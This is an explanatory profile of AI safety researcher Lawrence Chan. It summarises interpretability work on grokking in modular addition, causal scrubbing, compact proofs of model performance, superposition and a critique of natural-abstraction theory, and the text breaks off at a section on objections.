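# Lawrence Chan on grokking, causal scrubbing, natural abstractions and evaluations

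## Lawrence Chan's career and the study of grokking

Lawrence Chan is an AI safety researcher who posts on the forums LessWrong and the Alignment Forum as LawrenceC. He has helped reverse-engineer small neural networks and devise ways to test the resulting explanations of how they work. He has also criticised theoretical research programmes and worked on measuring what AI agents can do. He did most of this work with others.

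Chan earned degrees in computer science and economics at the University of Pennsylvania and then began a PhD at UC Berkeley under Anca Dragan and Stuart Russell, according to his biography at MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers. At Berkeley he studied how a machine can infer what people want from their imperfect choices. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) models a robot helping someone who is still learning their own preferences. It shows that better learners are not always easier to help, because some poor learners' choices reveal more about what they have just experienced. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) shows that a robot that treats a biased person's errors as random noise can do worse than one that makes no inference at all. With the right model of the bias, a robot can learn more from a biased person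 than from a perfectly rational one.

He next worked on interpretability and adversarial training at Redwood Research, an AI safety lab, according to METR's staff page. In January 2023 Chan joined METR, which tests what AI systems can do and was then called ARC Evals. He left that autumn, worked on interpretability, and returned in August 2024. Chan later wrote that leaving was a mistake "ex post", though it had made sense at the time. In November 2026 his LessWrong profile, LawrenceC, listed his employer as Cal OES, California's emergency services office, but gave no job title. State law requires AI developers to report critical safety incidents to that office, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*.

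A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's predictions are. Training loss is the loss on the examples used for training, and test loss is the loss on examples researchers keep back. A network that has only memorised its training examples therefore has a low training loss and a high test loss. Activations are the values inside the network while it processes an input. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out a trained network's algorithm from its weights and activations. A circuit is a part of the network that carries out one identifiable computation. In an ablation, researchers remove or replace part of the network's computation to see whether its behaviour changes.

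### How a small network adds

In 2022 Alethea Power and colleagues reported that small networks trained on arithmetic puzzles fitted their training examples early but failed on unseen ones. Much later, with the training loss already close to zero, the networks abruptly got the unseen examples right too. This delayed success is called grokking. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues studied the internals of one such network to find out what happens during the long delay.

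The task was addition modulo 113, which works like a clock with 113 hours, so 100 + 50 gives 150 − 113 = 37. There are 12,769 possible pairs of inputs, and the network trained on 30% of them. It was a one-layer transformer, a small version of the architecture used in language models. An embedding table turns each number into a list of 128 values, four attention heads move information between positions, a layer of 512 neurons processes the result, and an output layer gives each of the 113 possible answers a score, or logit. Training ran for 40,000 passes through the data (epochs) with weight decay, which continually shrinks the weights toward zero. Training accuracy quickly reached 100%, but test accuracy stayed low until around epoch 10,000 and then climbed to nearly 100%.

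The trained network's algorithm uses trigonometric functions with frequencies wₖ = 2πk/113, where k is a whole number.

1. The embedding turns the input a into cos(wₖa) and sin(wₖa), and does the same for b. Each number thereby becomes an angle on a circle, and k is the number of times the run from 0 to 113 goes round. Out of 56 possible frequencies, this network relied on five "key frequencies": k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.
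2. The attention and neuron layers add the angles, using the school identities cos(wₖ(a+b)) = cos(wₖa)cos(wₖb) − sin(wₖa)sin(wₖb) and sin(wₖ(a+b)) = sin(wₖa)cos(wₖb) + cos(wₖa)sin(wₖb).
3. For each candidate answer c, the output layer forms cos(wₖ(a+b−c)), which equals cos(wₖ(a+b))cos(wₖc) + sin(wₖ(a+b))sin(wₖc).
4. The output layer sums these cosines over the five frequencies, and the candidate with the highest total wins.

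Wrapping round at 113 doesn't change the cosines, because adding 113 to a number turns every angle by a whole number of circles. When c is the right answer, a+b−c is a multiple of 113, so each cosine reaches its maximum of 1. The table works through 100 + 50 with all five frequencies weighted equally, though the real network weights them somewhat differently.

| Frequency k | c = 37 (correct) | c = 38 | c = 45 |
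|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.37 | −0.99 |
| 41 | 1 | −0.65 | 0.82 |
| 42 | 1 | −0.69 | 0.99 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.97 | −0.42 |
| Total | 5 | −1.97 | 1.40 |

The last column shows why one frequency would not be enough. At k = 14, the wrong answer 45 scores 0.998, almost as high as the right answer, so a network using only that wave could barely separate the two. At k = 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.990. Several waves agree fully only at the right answer.

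### The evidence for the algorithm

After noticing periodic patterns, Nanda and colleagues applied a Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves, to the embedding table. Only six frequencies had appreciable strength, and the later layers used five of them. The matrix from neurons to logits consisted almost entirely of ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of those five frequencies. A weighted sum of five terms of the form cos(wₖ(a+b−c)) explained 95% of the variance in the logits across all input pairs and candidate answers. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a formula using a single frequency explained more than 85% of the neuron's variance.

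A good fit is only a correlation, so the ablations matter more. Removing any one key frequency from the logits raised the loss significantly, while removing everything except the key frequencies lowered it by 70%, which suggests that the rest was noise that hurt the network's performance. Replacing the 433 neurons' activations with their formulas raised the loss by only 3% and did not change accuracy. Deleting only the ten output directions raised the loss from about 0.0000002 to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 that comes from giving all 113 answers equal probability.

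That is strong evidence for the last steps of the algorithm, but weaker evidence for the middle, where the network adds the angles, because 79 neurons fell short of the 85% mark and a formula can match a neuron's output without describing how the neuron computes it. Chan and others later tested modular-addition networks more strictly, with causal scrubbing and in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*.

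### What happens before the jump

Because the researchers knew the final algorithm, they could go back and look for it at each stage of training. They used the ablations to build two progress measures, which are quantities that change smoothly and precede an abrupt change in performance.

Restricted loss is the loss when only a constant and the waves in a+b at the key frequencies are left in the logits. It measures how well the network would do using only the trigonometric circuit. Excluded loss is the loss on the training examples after removing only the key frequencies. Removing them raises the loss a lot for a network that depends on the circuit, but very little for one that memorises, because memorisation is spread over many frequencies.

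These two curves show three phases of training. Up to about epoch 1,400, the network memorises: training loss and excluded loss fall together, while restricted loss and test loss stay high. Circuit formation runs from epoch 1,400 to 9,400. Training and test loss stay roughly flat during this phase, but excluded loss climbs, restricted loss begins to fall and the total size of the weights shrinks as the network moves from memorised answers to trigonometry. Cleanup runs from epoch 9,400 to about 14,000. Weight decay removes the memorised material, which is now redundant and adds to the size of the weights, and test loss finally drops sharply. The sudden jump in performance therefore happens when the old solution is removed, some time after the new one has formed.

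Weight decay seems to drive the whole sequence. The networks never grokked without it or some other regularisation (any technique that discourages overfitting). The amount of data matters too. The networks generalised immediately when trained on 60% or more of the pairs, but still had not generalised after 40,000 epochs when trained on 10% or 20%.

According to the paper, Neel Nanda reverse-engineered the main network, found the algorithm, and discovered both loss measures and the three phases. Tom Lieberum had built the minimal setup and noticed the periodic patterns, and Jacob Steinhardt suggested looking for progress measures. Chan did much of the framing and technical writing, added a third measure, and checked whether the results held in other small transformers. His measure is the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality and which here measures how unevenly strength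 is spread over the frequencies. It rises sharply during cleanup, as the network concentrates on a few frequencies.

Chan checked other random starting points, two-layer networks, other prime moduli and other kinds of regularisation. Networks from four more runs of the original design all used the algorithm, but with three or four key frequencies instead of five, and different ones each time. According to the paper, every network trained with weight decay that generalised used some variation of the algorithm. The cosine formula sometimes fit loosely, explaining only 64% of the variance in the logits of one network trained on 80% of the pairs. Networks regularised by dropout (randomly switching neurons off during training) did not even have embeddings concentrated on a few frequencies.

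Nanda and colleagues acknowledge the main limits of their work. The analysis took a great deal of manual work, the measures apply to small networks on this one task, and nothing in the method predicts *when* grokking will occur. Part of the difficulty is that both losses depend on frequencies that a researcher identifies from the finished network. In a footnote, they suggest avoiding this for modular addition by computing excluded loss for all 56 frequencies and taking the highest, though a researcher would still need to know that the solution involves waves.

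### Why the delay occurs

The 2023 paper speculated that the delay came from a contest between a memorising and a generalising solution. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) turned this idea into a theory with testable consequences in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*. They define a circuit's efficiency as the size of the logits it produces for a given total size of weights. In their theory, grokking occurs when a network can form both a memorising and a generalising circuit, and the generalising one is more efficient but slower to learn. The network memorises first because that is quicker, and weight decay later shifts the weights to the generalising circuit, which can produce equally large logits with smaller weights.

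A memorising circuit has to store each new training example, so it becomes less efficient as the training set grows. A general rule is equally efficient for ten examples or ten thousand. There must therefore be a critical dataset size at which the two are equally efficient, and Varma and colleagues used this idea to make two new predictions. A network that has already grokked should lose its ability to generalise if training continues on a dataset below the critical size. Near the critical size, a network should jump late in training to mediocre rather than perfect test accuracy. They observed both effects, with a test accuracy of 83% in the second case. These successful predictions are stronger evidence than another explanation fitted to the original curves, but they concern how training ends and don't explain when the jump happens.

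Later work has made some progress on predicting when grokking happens. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that Truong and colleagues (2026) derived bounds on the delay. It grows with the logarithm of the ratio between the squared weight sizes of the memorising solution and the later one, and shrinks as weight decay acts faster. Yildirim also removed the delay on modular addition and multiplication by forcing the vectors passing through a transformer to have length one, so that the network could not store information in their size. Training and test accuracy then rose together from the start. Under the same constraint, networks trained on shuffles of five objects fitted the training data but never generalised, so this way of avoiding the delay depends on knowing the task's structure.

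The 2023 account also leaves unexplained why training produces waves. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose that frequencies compete within each neuron. In a two-layer network, every neuron starts with a random mixture of all frequencies. The frequency that starts strongest and best aligned between the neuron's input and output weights grows exponentially faster than the others and comes to dominate. This would explain Chan's finding that the key frequencies change with the random start. Their proofs mostly concern neurons that square their input, a simplification of the ones used in practice. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (October 2026) still treats the question of why the data for modular addition should push training toward waves as not fully answered.

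### One algorithm or several

*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) tests universality, the hypothesis that different networks arrive at similar internal solutions to the same task. If every network solved a task in its own way, reverse-engineering one would teach researchers little about the others. Bilal Chughtai led the project and ran the experiments, and Chan helped with framing, distilling and editing.

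They extended the task from addition to groups. A group is a set of operations that can be chained together and undone, such as the rotations of a polygon or the shuffles of a pack of cards. A representation writes each element of a group as a matrix, so that multiplying two matrices matches chaining the two operations. The proposed algorithm looks up the matrices for a and b, multiplies them, multiplies the result by the inverse of the matrix for each candidate c, and takes the trace, which is the sum of the diagonal entries. The trace is largest when the product is the identity matrix, which happens when c is the right answer. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2cos(wₖ(a+b−c)), so the trigonometric method from 2023 is a special case in which each key frequency corresponds to a different representation.

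Chughtai and colleagues tested two architectures on seven groups. In their analysis, all the networks used this family of circuits. However, networks with the same architecture and training data learned different representations, in different numbers and orders, depending on their random initialization. The researchers concluded that the results favoured weak universality, in which networks draw on a common set of components, over strong universality, in which they all use the same ones.

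The evidence for the multiplication step was the weakest. In the main network, trained on the 120 shuffles of five objects, the product of the two matrices accounted for only about 11% of the variance in the largest cluster of neurons. This component clearly mattered, because ablating it severely reduced performance and ablating the others did not, but the researchers explained how the neurons compute it only for the simplest, one-dimensional case. Stander and colleagues (2024) then reverse-engineered networks trained on shuffles under the same conditions and found a different mechanism, in which circuits sort shuffles into cosets, blocks such as "all shuffles that send the first card to third place". McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, regard this as refuting the universality claim.

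Zhong and colleagues (2023) named the Nanda algorithm for modular addition the Clock, because it adds angles, and argued that some networks use a different algorithm, the Pizza. The Pizza averages the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles, so it needs no multiplication in the attention layer. Finding two algorithms for one small task seemed to be evidence against universality.

McCracken and colleagues argue that the two are versions of one scheme. Each neuron responds to an approximate coset, their term for a band of numbers that lie close together when one counts round the circle in steps of a suitable size. Different frequencies give different bands, and the right answer lies where the bands overlap. They prove that a number of frequencies growing only with the logarithm of the modulus is enough for a comfortable margin, and they find about that many in trained networks.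 Networks can fit this description while differing considerably in how they carry out the scheme, so it explains less about mechanism than the phrase "one algorithm" suggests.

In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined the inputs to the neurons of a network that Zhong and colleagues had published as a Clock. Two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation in these inputs. The points formed a filled disc, as expected when a network adds the two positions, whereas a Clock would produce a circle. They conclude that the Clock circuit is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

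This challenges the second step of the 2023 algorithm, in which Nanda and colleagues described two of the four attention heads as multiplying sines by cosines. If the neurons receive a plain sum, the products must come from the neurons themselves. Yildirim's work also suggests this. He fixed attention to a uniform average, so it could not favor any token, and the networks still reached 100% test accuracy. These results do not challenge the waves in the embedding or the sum of cosines at the output. However, the disc result comes from networks for addition modulo 59, not from the original 2023 network.

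*The Discrete-Log Clock* (Nguyen, 2026) also found waves in networks trained on modular *multiplication*, which had seemed to earlier researchers to use every frequency at once. Nguyen repeated the 2023 setup with multiplication and relabelled each number by its exponent as a power of 3 (modulo 113, every number from 1 to 112 is such a power). Multiplying numbers means adding their exponents, and under the new labels the network used four key frequencies, with 496 of the 512 neurons each tuned to just one. The pattern appeared in about 80% of the random starts he tried.

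## Causal scrubbing and compact proofs as tests of an explanation

Nanda and colleagues designed their grokking ablations by hand, and a reader has to understand both the network and the explanation to judge whether those were the right experiments. Most interpretability research worked this way in 2022. *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), by Chan and seven colleagues at Redwood Research, presented a standard procedure for deriving a test from any precisely stated explanation. The post lists its authors alphabetically, so Chan's name coming first does not show how much of the work was his.

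### How causal scrubbing works

Causal scrubbing requires an explanation to be stated as a hypothesis with three parts, (G, I, c). G is a graph of the network's actual computation, in which each node is a calculation and each arrow passes a result to the next node. I is a smaller graph, the interpretation, whose nodes compute features that a person can understand. The map c pairs each node of I with its own node in G, and wherever an arrow joins two nodes of I, an arrow must also join the corresponding nodes of G. Unpaired nodes of G count as unimportant. Researchers may rewrite G in a more convenient form, such as by splitting a layer's output into two terms, as long as the rewritten graph gives the same output for every input in the dataset.

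The map links an activation to a feature without specifying how the activation encodes it. The test therefore relies on the weaker idea that if two inputs have the same value for a feature, their activations at the matching node should be interchangeable.

Redwood's example is a network that receives three numbers and predicts a true-or-false label. Under the hypothesis, node A computes whether the first number is greater than 3, node B does the same for the second number, and node D computes whether at least one of them is. The third number and another node, C, do not matter. Starting from the input (5, 6, 7), the algorithm works backwards from the output:

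1. For D, it picks a random input that also has a first or second number above 3, such as (8, 0, 4).
2. For A, it picks an input that agrees with (8, 0, 4) on whether the first number is above 3, such as (9, 7, 1). For B, it picks one that agrees on the second number, such as (2, 1, 6).
3. Only the first number should matter to A, so A receives its second and third numbers from yet another random input. B gets the same treatment for its first and third numbers.
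4. C takes its activation from any input at all.
5. The network computes D from this patchwork, and the researchers measure the loss against the original label.

Repeating this for many starting inputs gives an average "scrubbed" loss. If the explanation covers everything the network relies on, the scrubbed loss should match the original. If the network also used the third number, the random swaps would destroy that information and the loss would rise. All the swaps happen together, so the method gives a single score for the whole explanation.

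### Why it resamples

Earlier studies often tested a component by setting its activations to zero or to their mean. Redwood preferred to resample them from other inputs, because researchers who call a component "unimportant" usually mean that it carries no information relevant to the task, not that the network would work equally well with it deleted. A resampled activation keeps its usual range and variability and loses only its connection with the current input.

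Replacing an activation with zero or its mean may give the network a value that never occurs in normal operation, which can raise or lower the loss for reasons unrelated to the hypothesis. The replacement also removes the activation's variation. Suppose a network normally uses component M2, but dropout training has made it rely on M3 when M2 outputs zero. Setting M2 to zero would barely hurt performance, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that M2 does nothing. Replacing M2's output with its output on another input would reveal its role, because the network would then use the wrong information.

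Redwood researchers had run into a related problem with averages while studying how the language model GPT-2 small completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Some attention heads detect the repeated name. Replacing their outputs with averages over similar sentences had little effect at first, because the averages still carried the information that *some* name appeared twice.

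### Parentheses and repeated text

Redwood first tested its explanation of a small transformer that decides whether a string of parentheses is balanced. Claim 1 was that three attention heads pass the important information to the output. Two of them check that the string starts with an opening parenthesis and has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, and the third checks that no parenthesis closes before it opens. Claim 2 specified where the first two heads get their information, and claim 3 did the same for the third head.

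| Claims tested | Performance recovered |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 88% |
| 1 and 3 | 84% |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 72% |

The score falls as the explanation becomes more specific, because a more specific explanation permits more swaps. The full version combines activations from up to 51 different inputs in a single run. Redwood concluded that the explanation was subtly wrong in several ways, about either the features or the routes that information takes.

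The percentage compares three losses:

recovered = (shuffled loss − scrubbed loss) / (shuffled loss − original loss)

The shuffled loss comes from pairing the network's outputs with randomly reordered labels. The original network, with a loss of 0.0003, scores 100%, and a network whose outputs are unrelated to the labels scores 0%.

Scores on this scale can look better than they are, because a confident network with shuffled labels is often confidently wrong, which gives it a higher loss than admitting ignorance would. Suppose the two answers are equally common and the network always gives the right one a probability of 99.97%. Its loss is then about 0.0003, and its loss with shuffled labels is about 4.06. Answering "50%" every time gives a loss of only 0.69, so a network that knew nothing would "recover" 83%. Redwood chose the baseline because it wanted to explain the network's actual guesses,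 including their confidence, but the calculation shows why recovering 72% does not mean that an explanation is 72% correct.

The other experiment concerned induction heads, attention heads that continue repeated text. If "A B" appeared earlier and "A" appears again, an induction head predicts "B". In the simple account, a head in the first layer labels each token (a word or piece of a word) with the one before it, and the induction head attends to a token labeled "A". Redwood tested this account on a two-layer, attention-only language model, using web text in which induction was likely to help. The account recovered only 35% of performance.

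The researchers then let the induction head match three consecutive tokens instead of one, and let more of the first layer's output at the current position reach it. They also gave special treatment to three first-layer heads that attend to earlier copies of the current token. The revised account recovered 86%. This shows how the score can guide research, but the researchers could see the score while revising, so the 86% is not an independent test of the final version.

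### What the test misses

Causal scrubbing cannot distinguish two features that always occur together in the dataset, since both permit the same swaps. Even if the features are imperfectly correlated, a researcher who mistakes an A-detector for a B-detector may see little change in the loss. Rare features are difficult to test because if only one text has a particular name in a particular set of positions, the algorithm has nothing to swap it with. The algorithm also requires exact matches, so for a continuous quantity, a value of 0.71 cannot replace 0.72.

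A false hypothesis can pass causal scrubbing. A network may use a rule of thumb together with a second circuit that suppresses the rule where it doesn't apply. On a dataset where the rule always applies, the second circuit only makes performance worse, so an explanation that leaves it out can score well while overstating how much the rule contributes. Scrubbing can also improve performance by accident, when it breaks up correlated noise that was causing errors. Redwood Research proposed letting an adversary add detail to a hypothesis wherever that would change the score most, which would expose such omissions.

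The algorithm visits a node once for every path from that node to the output, and in the worst case the number of paths grows exponentially with the size of the interpretation.

A group at Stanford had been developing a similar method, causal abstraction, since 2020, according to Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations*. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) presents it as a theoretical foundation for mechanistic interpretability. Both methods map a simple graph onto a network and test it by swapping activations, but causal abstraction also makes swaps that *should* change the answer. In the number example, a researcher could run the network on (5, 0, 4) but swap in A's activation from (2, 0, 4). The simple graph then predicts "false" instead of "true", and the researcher checks whether the network's output changes to match.

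Causal scrubbing never makes that swap. When a reader suggested adding such tests, one of the method's developers replied that the tests might push the network into unfamiliar states, where even a correct explanation could fail. Early causal abstraction studies made one swap at a time, but later ones made several at once. Readers who compared the methods found cases where they give different verdicts, but were unsure how common these cases are.

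### The dispute over the scores

Buck Shlegeris, one of the eight authors, later reviewed the project in a comment under the post and still considered the metric by far the most reasonable one available. He thought its main contribution was negative, because it showed that induction heads were not the simple circuit many people had described and gave mediocre results on GPT-2's name completion. In one test of the name-completion explanation, the scrubbed network kept about half of its original preference for the correct name, and in a stricter test it kept only 22%. Redwood abandoned interpretability a few months later. Shlegeris thought nobody had ever produced a very faithful explanation of a network beyond toy scale, and wrote, "I wish we'd never bothered with trying to produce faithful explanations."

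Chan replied, in a comment that also appears in *All of LawrenceC's Comments + Replies*, that other researchers had made some use of the method. Two of them had used similar tests to confirm their solutions to a set of interpretability puzzles. Chan had written his own implementation to check the work on modular addition and groups, and found that "the modular arithmetic results held up quite well". He gave no score and didn't say how well the group explanations had held up. He agreed that the method's use was limited partly because its results kept indicating that explanations were not very faithful. Shlegeris accepted that the uses were "non-zero".

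Chan and Shlegeris disagree less than it first appears, since Chan's successes come from tiny models and Shlegeris is pessimistic about larger ones. Later work challenged the 2023 account of how networks multiply sines and cosines. Chan's check may not settle that question, because causal scrubbing tests which information a node carries, and two different calculations can carry the same information.

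One of the authors said in another comment that they no longer knew how to interpret the scores. They would have been inclined to accept an explanation that scored 95% as basically correct. With much lower scores, they thought the explanations could plausibly be either good enough for safety work or "so wrong as to be basically useless". They proposed judging an explanation by what it helps people do, such as constructing inputs that fool the network.

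Few researchers adopted a common standard afterwards. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024), a survey of the field, found that most studies still used ad hoc evaluations. Other attempts at a standard include *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, which uses statistical tests to check whether each of six published circuits preserves the model's behaviour and has no unnecessary parts.

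### Explanations as short proofs

Chan's next approach used proofs instead of the random swaps. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) judge an explanation by how short a proof it allows and how much accuracy that proof guarantees. Jason Gross led the project. Chan led the writing, turned informal claims into theorem statements and devised a measure of how much each proof leaves unexplained.

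Each proof consists of a program that takes a network's weights and returns a number, and a theorem that this number never exceeds the network's true accuracy. The researchers estimate the proof's length by counting the program's arithmetic operations. A program that always returns zero gives a valid proof that is short but useless. Running the network on every possible input gives its exact accuracy, but the proof is extremely long. Understanding the network should make it possible to skip most of this checking and still prove a bound close to the true accuracy.

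Compact proofs assign the worst possible value to whatever the explanation leaves out, while causal scrubbing assigns a typical one. Their guarantee therefore covers even rare combinations of errors, which random sampling could miss.

The task was to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63, which allows 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, inputs. The researchers trained 151 one-layer transformers with a single attention head and no neuron layer, and the models averaged 99.92% accuracy. The head puts about 3.4 times as much attention on a number as on the number just below it, then copies what it attends to, so the model usually outputs the largest number.

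The "cubic" proof uses a little of this understanding. It checks only sequences with at most three distinct numbers: the largest, the last, and one other. A mathematical property of attention guarantees that the network is right on an input if it is right on every such sequence that can be formed from the input's numbers. The number of cases grows with the cube of the vocabulary size instead of its fourth power. "Sub-cubic" proofs avoid checking every combination of three numbers by treating all sufficiently small numbers together and assuming the worst about them, which is reasonable because the attention head gives them little weight.

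| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.31% | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic, simpler bounding | 2²¹ | 34.9% | 2¹³ |

The cubic proof needs about four million times fewer operations than checking every input, and its accuracy bound is less than five percentage points lower. The next sixteenfold reduction in operations lowers the bound by another 25 points. The last column is Chan's measure, the number of free values still needed to describe the network's behaviour, given the structure the proof assumes. With no explanation, that means 64 output scores for each of the 64⁴ inputs, or 2³⁰ values. Shorter proofs generally leave fewer values unexplained.

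The last two rows differ only in how the proof bounds a sum. Suppose two terms depend on the same number. Finding the worst case of each term separately allows the number to have a different value in each, which is impossible, so the guarantee is weaker than it needs to be. Moving most of the dependence on the shared number into one term before finding the worst cases doubled the guaranteed accuracy. A low guarantee may therefore result from a clumsy proof or a poor explanation.

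Comparing the 151 networks gives more direct evidence that faithfulness matters. Some proofs assume that attention depends only on a number's size. Proofs of the same length gave tighter guarantees for networks where this assumption was closer to the truth. In the clearest case, how closely the assumption held accounted for 41% of the variation in the guarantee. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs on these grounds for assessing both the accuracy and the simplicity of an explanation.

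The main obstacle is accumulating error. Four matrices determine how the head distributes its attention, and Gross and colleagues could replace the product of these matrices with a very simple matrix and make only a small error. When they simplified each matrix separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst possible way, the bound on the total error was orders of magnitude too large, which made the guarantee useless. The real errors mostly don't accumulate, but proving this requires a reason why. The researchers suspect that often no short, understandable reason exists, in which case a large network could be reliable without having a compact proof of it. They suggest settling for arguments about typical errors instead of worst-case ones.

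### What the neurons add

The networks that pick the largest number had no MLP, the layer of neurons that does much of the computation in ordinary transformers. *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, which Chun Hei Yip, Rajashree Agrawal, Chan and Gross released in December 2024, extends the approach to a network with an MLP.

They studied networks of the Pizza type, in which each neuron receives a plain sum of a wave in a and a wave in b. For a frequency w and a neuron with phase φ (the starting point of its wave), a school identity gives

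cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ) = 2 cos(w(a−b)/2) cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ).

The neuron then applies a ReLU, which keeps positive values and turns negative ones into zero. Its connection to the candidate answer c has a weight of about cos(wc + 2φ). If the neurons' phases are spread evenly round the circle, adding up their contributions approximates an integral, apart from a factor that depends on a−b:

∫ ReLU(cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)) cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a+b−c)).

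The right-hand side is the cosine from the grokking work. Each neuron acts like one of the thin rectangles used to estimate the area under a curve. This explains how neurons can produce the required wave without any multiplication by the attention heads. It also lets us prove a useful guarantee about the MLP in time proportional to its number of parameters, because the proof can bound the approximation error instead of checking every pair of inputs.

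### Chan's views on interpretability research

Chan is wary of the field's claims, including those about his own subject. He wrote in a forum discussion that one of the field's biggest problems is "fooling yourself and thinking you've discovered something profound", and gave "understood grokking" as an example of a result that outsiders have little reason to consider real. He also saw memorisation as a reason for pessimism about explaining large networks in full, because language models can recite arbitrary strings from their training data, and there may be no mechanism behind such a string more enlightening than the string itself. He still defended exploratory work against the complaint that it solved no immediate safety problem, because it aimed to understand models in general.

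His 2024 post "Superposition is not 'just' neuron polysemanticity" distinguishes polysemanticity, in which a neuron responds to several unrelated concepts, from superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by using directions that are almost at right angles. Superposition would explain polysemanticity, but Chan gave other possible causes. The features might be exactly at right angles without lining up with individual neurons, the network might encode them nonlinearly, or it might not use separate features at all. The distinction matters for sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a network's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, because they could fail to recover features that the network encodes nonlinearly.

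In 2023 Chan and Marius Hobbhahn considered whether researchers should publish interpretability findings at all, since a better understanding of networks might help people build more powerful ones sooner. They concluded that it depends on how much a finding helps alignment compared with capabilities. They recommended publishing low-risk work widely, and showing work that could greatly advance capabilities to a few trusted people and organisations first. In 2026 Chan was sceptical of the stronger claims in the paper *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*.

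## The critique of natural abstractions and of deep learning theory

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda found that networks trained on the same group operation can learn different representations. The alignment researcher John Wentworth expects much more agreement about everyday concepts. He has worked since about 2020 on natural abstractions, compact summaries of a system that many different minds or models would learn to use. *Natural Abstractions* (Jenner, Lang and Chan, 2023) summarised this programme, proved two of its theorems and criticised it. Erik Jenner wrote most of the post and Leon Lang most of the mathematics. Chan proved the Telephone Theorem and wrote most of the survey of related work.

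### Wentworth's two hypotheses

Jenner and colleagues separated two claims that readers often treated as one. The Universality Hypothesis is that many cognitive systems learn similar abstractions. The Redundant Information Hypothesis is that those abstractions are functions of information recoverable from many different parts of a system.

Their main example, from Wentworth, is a rotating gear. Anyone can work out how fast the gear is turning from any small patch of it, by dividing the average speed of the patch's atoms by the patch's distance from the axle. They can also measure the temperature from any patch. But a distant patch contains no usable information about the exact motion of a single atom. Different observers might track the gear's speed, mass or temperature, but none would track that atom.

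Wentworth thinks most information, like the atom's motion, is lost over distance because physical interactions are local and noisy. Information about one place has to pass through many others to reach a distant one, and some of it is lost at each step. Only what remains is useful for predicting things far away, so he expects minds with very different goals to learn the same small set of facts.

The Universality Hypothesis also includes the less obvious claim that natural abstractions form a roughly discrete set. Speed and temperature are natural ways to describe a gear, but "speed plus 0.3 times temperature" is not, even though it can also be determined from any patch of the gear. Redundancy alone therefore cannot define a natural abstraction.

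If AI systems share human concepts, alignment becomes easier, because researchers could look for a concept such as "honesty" inside a network and direct the system toward it. In the best case, human values would themselves be natural abstractions. Researchers might first have to make AI systems share our concepts if they don't already. Wentworth also hoped that a theory of abstraction would help define terms such as "agency" and give interpretability researchers a mathematical description of what to look for in a network. Jenner and colleagues found these connections plausible but doubted that the theory would speed up alignment research in general.

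### The Telephone Theorem

The theorem is named after telephone, the children's game in which a whispered message passes down a line. The mathematical version is a Markov chain X₀ → X₁ → X₂ → …, in which each variable depends on the earlier ones only through its immediate predecessor. The mutual information I(X₀; Xₜ) is the number of bits of information that Xₜ gives about X₀.

Chan proved that at every step there is a summary fₜ(Xₜ) that keeps everything Xₜ reveals about X₀, and that these summaries converge. The smallest such summary is the conditional distribution P(X₀ | Xₜ), which is what someone who sees only Xₜ should believe about the start. The proof runs roughly as follows:

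1. The information I(X₀; Xₜ) can never increase along the chain, and it cannot fall below zero, so it approaches a limit.
2. Far enough along, any two steps t < u therefore differ in information by less than some tiny ε.
3. Because Xᵤ depends on X₀ only through Xₜ, this difference equals I(X₀; Xₜ | Xᵤ), the extra information that Xₜ gives to someone who already knows Xᵤ.
4. If the extra information is nearly zero, then P(X₀ | Xₜ, Xᵤ) is close to P(X₀ | Xᵤ). By the Markov property it also equals P(X₀ | Xₜ).
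5. The summaries at t and u are therefore nearly the same, and the full proof turns this into convergence in probability, meaning that the chance of a noticeable gap from the limit shrinks to zero.

Suppose a chain starts with a fair coin toss, recorded as 0 or 1, and each step flips the record with probability 0.1. A second chain copies the record exactly.

| Steps | Bits left, noisy chain | Confidence in the recorded value, noisy chain | Bits left, exact copy |
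|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53 | 90% | 1 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 66% | 1 |
| 10 | 0.008 | 55% | 1 |
| Limit | 0 | 50% | 1 |

If a message contained both records, only the exact copy would survive in the limit. Wentworth concluded more generally that, in the long run, a system either conserves information perfectly or loses it completely, and that only "deterministic constraints", quantities exactly equal in two parts of a system, conserve it.

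Jenner and colleagues thought this reading went beyond the theorem. The summaries need not be equal at any finite step, and in the noisy chain they never are, because the confidence keeps changing as it approaches 50%. The theorem also doesn't limit the summary's size. A chain that perfectly copies a million-bit message satisfies the theorem with a million-bit summary.

### Objections and replies

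Wentworth answered the post in its comments and accepted a good deal of it.

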